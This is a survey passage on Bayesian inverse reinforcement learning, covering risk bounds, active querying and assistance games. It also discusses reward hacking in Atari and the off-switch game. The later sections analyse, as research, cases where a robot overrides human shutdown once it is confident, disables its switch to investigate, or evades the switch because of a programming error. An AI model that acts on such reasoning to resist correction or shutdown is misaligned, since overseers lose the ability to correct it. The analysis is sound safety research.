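Choosing a policy cautiously requires a measure of risk, and researchers have borrowed two from finance. The value-at-risk of a loss at level q is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least q. If the 95% value-at-risk is 2, the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2, but it could exceed 2 by a lot. Conditional value-at-risk accounts for the size of these losses by averaging over the worst outcomes. For returns at the 10% level, it is the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior.

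Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used value-at-risk to bound the loss of any policy, including one that an engineer wrote by hand. Their algorithm samples N rewards from the posterior and, under each, subtracts the policy's value from the optimal policy's. Doubling a reward would double this loss without changing anyone's behaviour, so they fix the scale by making the absolute feature weights sum to one. The algorithm then sorts the losses and, for 95% confidence, returns the one at position

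k = ⌈Nq + 1.645 √(Nq(1−q)) − 1/2⌉

With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, this is the 961st smallest loss rather than the 950th, with the extra 11 places allowing for sampling error. The formula assumes the samples are independent, but successive samples from PolicyWalk are correlated, so the real confidence is lower unless the learner keeps only widely spaced ones.

In 200 random 9 by 9 gridworlds, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it exceeded the true loss 98% of the time. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which does not require a posterior, averaged 143 after one demonstration and would take 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

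Brown and Niekum also ranked three driving policies from a single demonstration of collision-free driving. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Their bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, respectively, which ranked the policies correctly. A bound based only on how often each feature occurred ranked the safe policy worst, because its lane choices differed most from the demonstrator's.

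These guarantees hold relative to the posterior, so they can fail if the model of the expert is wrong. When the expert acted randomly 20% of the time, rationality coefficients from just above 1 to 10 gave reliable bounds. With a coefficient of 50, the learner treated the mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bounds often understated the loss.

### Does caution pay?

A learner can also optimise a risk measure directly. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested this on 100 gridworlds, comparing policies that maximise the mean return over the whole posterior with cautious policies that maximise the mean return over the worst tenth of the posterior. Each method chose a policy using its own posterior, and the last two columns use ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, but posterior averages can exceed 100.

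| Method | Policy | Return under the true reward | Mean return over the posterior | Return in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's near-exact sampling, caution raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 points, which is within the standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3. A paired comparison on the same gridworlds might detect a real difference, but it would be small. With QVIRL, caution lowered the mean return by almost 17 points and raised the worst-tenth return by only 0.7, probably because QVIRL approximates the tail of the posterior less well than its centre. Caution helped a great deal only with AVRIL, whose mean policy was worse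 than acting at random.

The gains may be small partly because maximising the mean already steers the policy away from most unknown states. The optimal policy for the true reward is not steered away from them in this way, and it scored −4.1 in the worst tenth. Gridworlds with Gaussian rewards also contain no rare catastrophes, which are the usual argument for caution, so this test provides little evidence about settings that do.

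### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Until 2020, performance bounds of this kind were out of reach for video games, because each sampled reward required solving the game again. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided the planning by changing the evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, takes a set of trajectories and judgements about which of two is better. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers trajectory τ_j to τ_i is

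exp(αR(τ_j)) / [exp(αR(τ_i)) + exp(αR(τ_j))]

Here R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, so no Q-values are needed. A pretrained neural network turns each game screen into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner adds up each trajectory's features once and then needs only a few multiplications to test each new set of weights. With 66 comparisons among 12 trajectories, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for one sample. But the faster method relies on comparisons between trajectories, and in small gridworlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better.

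The linear form also makes bounds quick to compute, because one estimate of a policy's expected features gives its return under every sampled reward. Brown and colleagues used this to look for reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the learned reward without doing the task. In the shooting game Beam Rider, they evaluated four partly trained players and noticed that the better ones also played for longer. A learned reward that gave a small positive value to every step could therefore have ranked them correctly, so they also tested a policy that does nothing until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of the four players, so choosing by the mean would have selected this useless policy. The bound revealed the problem, because the policy's fifth-percentile return was −1,557, against 31.5 for the best player.

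The opposite happened in Breakout. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points in the real game, far above the best demonstration's 32. Its fifth-percentile return under the posterior was −370, while a policy that never released the ball got 1.0, so a learner that ranked policies by this bound would have rejected the best player. The demonstrators had never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior could not rule out that hitting them was bad. A low bound can mean that a policy goes beyond the evidence, and some such policies are excellent. Brown and colleagues then added one ranked trajectory from each of the two policies, and the fifth-percentile returns became 289 for the high-scoring policy and −13.5 for the one that never released the ball, reversing their order.

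### Auditing a language model

In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied reward posteriors to language models by adapting AVRIL's objective to treat each token as an action. They aimed to improve reward models and fine-tuning. Their objective keeps the coefficient λ, which can set the posterior's width regardless of the evidence.

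In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) focused on the uncertainty in the inferred reward. They tried to infer from a model's outputs what its training had rewarded, and tested this on models whose training reward they knew. They fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters to get low scores from a toxicity classifier, then collected each model's completions of the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Treating the later completion as preferred, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a reward linear in fixed text features, and approximated the posterior with a Gaussian with independent weights. They processed the comparisons in five equal batches, using the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next.

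They tested the posterior mean by using it as the reward for fine-tuning the original model. With the mean from round 1, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. This is good evidence that more comparisons gave a better reward, but because the fine-tuning used only the mean, it doesn't show that the learner's uncertainty estimates helped.

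Bou and colleagues credit the sequential updating, and an appendix compares it with fitting in a single round. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same (0.752 for five rounds, 0.760 for one), but the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, a measure of its volume, was −897 for five rounds and −196 for one. With the same data, exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior either way, because multiplying the likelihoods batch by batch gives the same product as multiplying them all at once. If both fits used the same comparisons, the difference comes from the approximation or the optimiser, which ran for 3,000 steps in every round and so may have run five times as long in the sequential version. If the single round used fewer comparisons, the difference is partly due to the amount of data.

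The shrinkage is also a weak sign of success. Bou and colleagues read a steady fall in volume as evidence of decreasing ambiguity, and an increase as a warning of conflicting data. But in their model, the best-fitting variance σ² of each weight satisfies

1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + Σ α² E[p(1−p)] (Δφ)²

where the sum runs over the comparisons, p is the predicted probability of the observed preference, and Δφ is the difference in that weight's feature between the two completions. No term in the sum can be negative, and swapping the preferred and rejected completions leaves p(1−p) unchanged for any given weights. A fully optimised posterior would therefore shrink in every round even if a coin toss had labelled the pairs.

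The posterior's width did help detect altered outputs. When Bou and colleagues injected irrelevant marker words, the variance of the inferred reward separated marked from clean outputs with a score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, while the toxicity classifier scored about 0.57. This variance had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance of a text's features from the training data. An auditor can therefore use it to flag unfamiliar text, but needs other tests to check whether the inferred reward is right on familiar text.

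### Choosing what to ask

A learner can request evidence by asking the expert what to do in a particular state. Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced this active form of IRL in 2009. Their rule queries the state where the learner is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities, as measured by entropy. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this ignores how serious a mistake would be. Their rule, ActiveVaR, queries the state from which the learner's current policy has the highest value-at-risk, and stops once this maximum falls below a chosen threshold. In 8 by 8 gridworlds, it reduced the policy's loss faster than the entropy rule did. In a gridworld with barriers, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss close to zero.

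Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how ActiveVaR can query the wrong state. Both actions in state 0 lead to state 1, one with a reward of +2 and the other with −2. Both actions in state 1 end the episode, with +10 or −10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state, so suppose it tosses a coin. With γ = 0.9, its loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from state 0 and 10 from state 1. ActiveVaR queries state 0 because the loss from there is larger, even though most of that loss comes from the later choice in state 1. Averaged over the two starting states, the loss is 10.5. Learning the right action in state 0 reduces it only to 9.5, while learning the right action in state 1 would reduce it to 1.

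Their own rule, PAC-EIG, uses immediate regret, which is the loss from taking one action of the learner's policy and acting optimally afterwards. For each state and alternative action, it classifies this regret as zero, small (below ε(1−γ)) or large. It then selects the question with the highest expected information gain about these categories. The goal is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, meaning one whose total regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. In the two-state example, PAC-EIG chooses state 1 if ε is large enough, but with a small ε it scores both states equally because both answers are then necessary.

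PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee for imperfect experts. As long as no policy meets the goal, some state must have a real chance of a large regret, and watching the expert there yields at least a minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this minimum bounds the expected number of queries:

4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A|−1)⁴ |S|² / [δ (1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))²]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, α = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries. The gridworlds in the paper have a fifth action, staying put, which raises it to about 9.1 trillion.

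In the experiments on 10 by 10 gridworlds with those settings, the learner met the goal by step 50, with one expert action per step. The successful rule was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state's regret by how often the learner's policy visits it. The weighting helped because episodes began in only two states, so much of the grid hardly mattered. Plain PAC-EIG, which the theorem covers, did about as well as ActiveVaR and worse than the variant. In 8 by 8 gridworlds where episodes could begin anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules.

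The theorem therefore doesn't help in planning how many queries to make, but it does rule out getting stuck. A 2023 rule by Kweon and colleagues can get stuck. It favours starting states from which the expert's actions are hardest to predict, and in one test it kept querying a jail cell forever because no action there made any difference.

All of these rules need a posterior whose uncertainty responds to the answers. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) let three methods choose up to 30 starting states for short demonstrations in gridworlds. QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries. In the spacecraft-landing task, where exact sampling is too slow to serve as a reference, QVIRL's queries clearly beat random ones, whether they were chosen with ActiveVaR or to gain information about the reward. The simulated experts in these tests answered each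 query as if no one were learning from them, unlike a person trying to teach.

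## Assistance games and wrong models of the human

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has reasons to act differently. Making coffee efficiently teaches the robot very little, so she might instead show it where she keeps the spare beans and let it make a few bad cups. Standard Bayesian IRL cannot represent this kind of teaching because it models the person as acting alone. Assistance games model the person and the robot as sharing a task.

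### From watching to sharing a task

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed three principles for beneficial AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues described apprenticeship learning through Bayesian IRL as a "possible operationalization" of these principles in 2025, and repeated the claim in 2026. The prior does represent initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations are human behaviour. But a posterior over someone's rewards doesn't determine what the machine should do with it, so the objective in the first principle has to be specified separately. The connection is also a later interpretation, since Bayesian IRL was introduced in 2007, twelve years before the book.

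Russell had already co-written a formal model in which the machine works for the person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a robot that learns how much people want coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. They therefore make the human's reward the robot's objective and have the robot learn what that reward is.

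The assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. It has states, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that only the human observes, though both players know the prior over θ. In each step, both players see the state, act and receive the same reward. The human therefore gains from teaching the robot about θ, and the robot gains from learning about it, although the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning.

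Planning for two players with private information is extremely hard in general, but in this game θ is the only private information, so the problem reduces to planning for a single agent that can't see part of the state. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot needs no other record of the past.

### Why the person teaches

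The 2016 paper illustrates teaching with a game in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the mean of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

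At the optimum she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Teaching raises the total reward, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3. The example therefore proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it doesn't show that they lose much reward.

The differences were larger in a simulated navigation task. The expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher, even though it still interpreted her movements as those of an expert.

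### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to engineers who write reward functions. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps without lava, so her reward function doesn't account for lava, and a robot that optimizes it as written may drive through lava.

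The method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Let w̃ be the weights she writes for features of the terrain, w the weights she really has in mind, and φ̃ the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training map when it follows w̃. The model is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(α w·φ̃) / Z(w)

so Alice is likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training map. Z(w) sums over every reward that she could have written, and it varies with w, like the denominator missing from the 2007 paper. Each term also requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate the sum from a sample of alternative rewards or borrow a normalising term from maximum-entropy IRL. The borrowed term amounts to running IRL on α imaginary demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces.

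On a map without lava, the reward weight for lava has no effect on behaviour, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If the prior is centred on zero, a robot that maximises expected reward has no reason to avoid lava. "Inverse Reward Design" therefore made the robot plan for the worst of its sampled rewards. In the simplest tests, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took its given reward function literally. It did worse when it saw the terrain only through a classifier that had never been trained on lava.

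Worst-case planning also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), reduces the uncertainty by asking the designer to specify a separate reward for each of several environments and treating these rewards as independent evidence.

The 2016 paper on the assistance game cites Ramachandran and Amir's noisy expert as one example of a fixed human policy. It also calls its own theorem on acting after the learning phase a "straightforward extension" of their result on the mean reward. The theorem uses the part of that result about expected reward, which is correct. *Inverse Reward Design* doesn't cite them, and credits its IRL approximation to Ziebart and colleagues. Its Bayesian structure resembles Ramachandran and Amir's, but that doesn't establish direct influence.

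### The off-switch calculation

If a machine can't learn anything more about the reward, it can replace its posterior with the mean. An off switch changes this, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

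Suppose the robot's action is worth +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A person who knows the action's value and makes no mistakes will allow it only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The paper proves that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

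Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 2(1 − e) − 0.4 × 2e = 1.2 − 2e, which is better than acting when e is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting yields 1.96 and deferring yields 1.98 − 2e, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.01. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess.

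Whether the robot should defer also depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −20 instead of −2, a robot that is 99% sure should defer to anyone with an error rate below about 0.09. A Boltzmann-rational person also makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With outcomes of +2 and −2, her error rate is 1/(1 + exp(2α)), so α must exceed 0.20 for the less certain robot to defer and 2.30 for the more certain one.

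### When the machine has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", is that uncertainty about a person's preferences gives a machine a reason to defer to her only while it expects to learn from her. Once it has taken in the available evidence, it will act on its own estimate of her preferences. If that estimate is wrong, the machine will no longer expect to learn anything useful from her attempts to correct it.

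This can happen quickly. Suppose the person's error rate is 0.05, her errors are independent, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the action is good. One approval raises that probability to 0.966. Deferring again would help only if her error rate were below 0.034, so the robot should go ahead. Even if she said "stop" the second time, the two answers would cancel out and return the probability to 0.6, where acting is still better than switching off.

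The robot may not need to be confident before it disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the original example, this would yield 1.16 if the robot's investigation had an error rate of 0.02, whereas deferring to a person with an error rate of 0.1 would yield 1.0.

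One reply is that overriding a mistaken person can be right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether ignoring a shutdown command from someone likely to be mistaken is desirable or a flaw. If the robot's posterior is correct, overriding the person improves the expected outcome by the robot's calculation and by the person's. But the reply doesn't cover the case where the posterior is wrong, which is when an off switch is most needed.

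Another reply is that some uncertainty will remain because demonstrations never identify the reward completely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, since in the numbers above a robot at 0.966 is still uncertain and overrides anyway. The robot must be uncertain whether this particular action is good, and the human must be able to resolve that uncertainty better than the robot can.

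Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to defer but also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot performed best when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Errors outside the prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. With probability 0.1, the robot has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. The error occurs together with θ = 1 5% of the time, and the outcome is then worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other case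 is worth more than 2, so the overall expected value is negative.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a working robot shut itself down. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit.

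A wider prior would fix this particular bug. Suppose the faulty robot allowed that its sign might be wrong, and the person ordered a mistaken shutdown 1% of the time. Based on the shutdown order alone, the robot would obey if its prior probability of a sign error were above about 1.1%. This small probability is enough because the potential loss is large and the order is strong evidence of the error.

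However, designers can add hypotheses only for errors they anticipate. Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, and that the approximations needed in practice could contain errors too. The robot could also check whether its model predicts the person's orders, but if its software confuses a good action with a bad one, it may predict every order perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the system is faulty. It is difficult to ensure that the rest of the system has no incentive to disable this module.

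### Preferences or irrationality

Even without a bug, a robot can't determine from the data how rational the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Observing the person in more environments can resolve some of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL, but not this ambiguity between reward and planner.

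A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. But some of the simplest are absurd:

- The person has no preferences and acts out of habit.
- She gets a reward for whatever she happens to do, and always chooses the best action.
- She gets a penalty for whatever she happens to do, and always chooses the worst action.

Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so simplicity can't determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that realistic explanations are considerably more complex, because they must specify the extent of each human bias. They support this claim with qualitative arguments and state it as a conjecture.

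For a single choice with no later ones, the Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. It multiplies α by the value of each option, so a person with rationality coefficient −α and reward −R behaves exactly like one with α and R. In longer tasks, changing the two signs isn't enough, because optimal Q-values are calculated as if the person will choose the best actions later. The reversed person would also have to plan on choosing the worst ones. Bayesian IRL rules out the reversed explanation by assuming that α is positive. The off-switch decision is a single choice, so the robot needs this assumption to interpret it. A robot that considered both explanations equally likely would treat the person's decision as a coin toss, with e = 0.5. Deferring would then yield 0.2 in the original example, less than the 0.4 from acting.

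Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", because they concern what counts as rational behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people routinely infer each other's preferences and often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Bayesian IRL can use the same assumptions, but the accuracy of its posterior depends on how good they are.

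### Which mistakes the model tolerates

Many models of the human fit the assumption that people tend to choose better actions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. If the aim is to find a policy that is optimal for the true reward, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model succeeds with any human who might take any action but takes the best ones most often. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong value of α.

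Inferring α is still worthwhile, because a robot deciding whether to defer has to estimate how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good and considers error rates of 0.005 and 0.05 equally likely for the person. Only the average of these rates, 0.0275, affects the decision, and it is higher than the robot's own 0.01 chance of being wrong, so the robot should act. If the person's past decisions showed that the rate was 0.005, the robot should defer. With limited data, a wrong α can also distort the posterior, as it did when Brown and Niekum's learner assumed an expert far more reliable than the real one.

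None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the aim is only to find an optimal policy. Consider a person with γ = 0.5 who chooses between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 in the next step, which is worth 0.75 to her now. A learner that knows α and the immediate reward but assumes γ = 0.9 will mistake her impatience for a weaker preference and infer that the later reward is 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. Someone who discounts at 0.9 should wait for the 1.5, but the optimal policy under the inferred rewards takes the 1 immediately.

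These results require the optimal policies or ranking to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate expect small errors in the discount factor to do limited damage, but they did not analyse how the damage grows with the error.

Richer models of the human can remove some of the mismatch. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people who plan with familiar routines. For example, a taxi driver may drive to a place she knows well before heading to her destination, and a standard learner might conclude that she likes the detour. Cundy and Filan's algorithm considers every combination of routines and single actions that could have produced her route, using a sampler based on PolicyWalk. It predicted the goals of people playing a Wikipedia navigation game considerably better than standard Bayesian IRL did. But the number of combinations can grow exponentially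 with the number of states, and designers have to suspect a bias before they can model it.

### Larger assistance games

Earlier methods could solve assistance games only when the set of possible goals was small. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a planning method that needs exponentially less computation because it uses the fact that the human knows the reward. The method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational.

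Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled up to a game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. On unseen houses with a simulated person, the results were:

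| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections, too. After it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. These results are good evidence that large assistance games are solvable and that a model of human behaviour can be accurate enough to produce useful help. The experiment didn't test the off-switch argument, because the assistant had no opportunity to resist correction and a misplaced block reduced the score by only one point.

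Laidlaw and colleagues propose the approach as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. An assistant in such a game gains nothing from fooling a rater, because its reward depends on the person's real goal. But to train it, designers need to simulate people with known goals and predict how they will respond, so a wrong model of the human remains a problem.

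*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees her current preference, which may have changed, and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions per player, there are about 30 billion pairs of human and assistant policies. The algorithms' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

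The assistant in this model observes the reward after each round, which a Bayesian IRL learner never does. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, in which she computes a joint plan from her past preferences and carries out her part of it.
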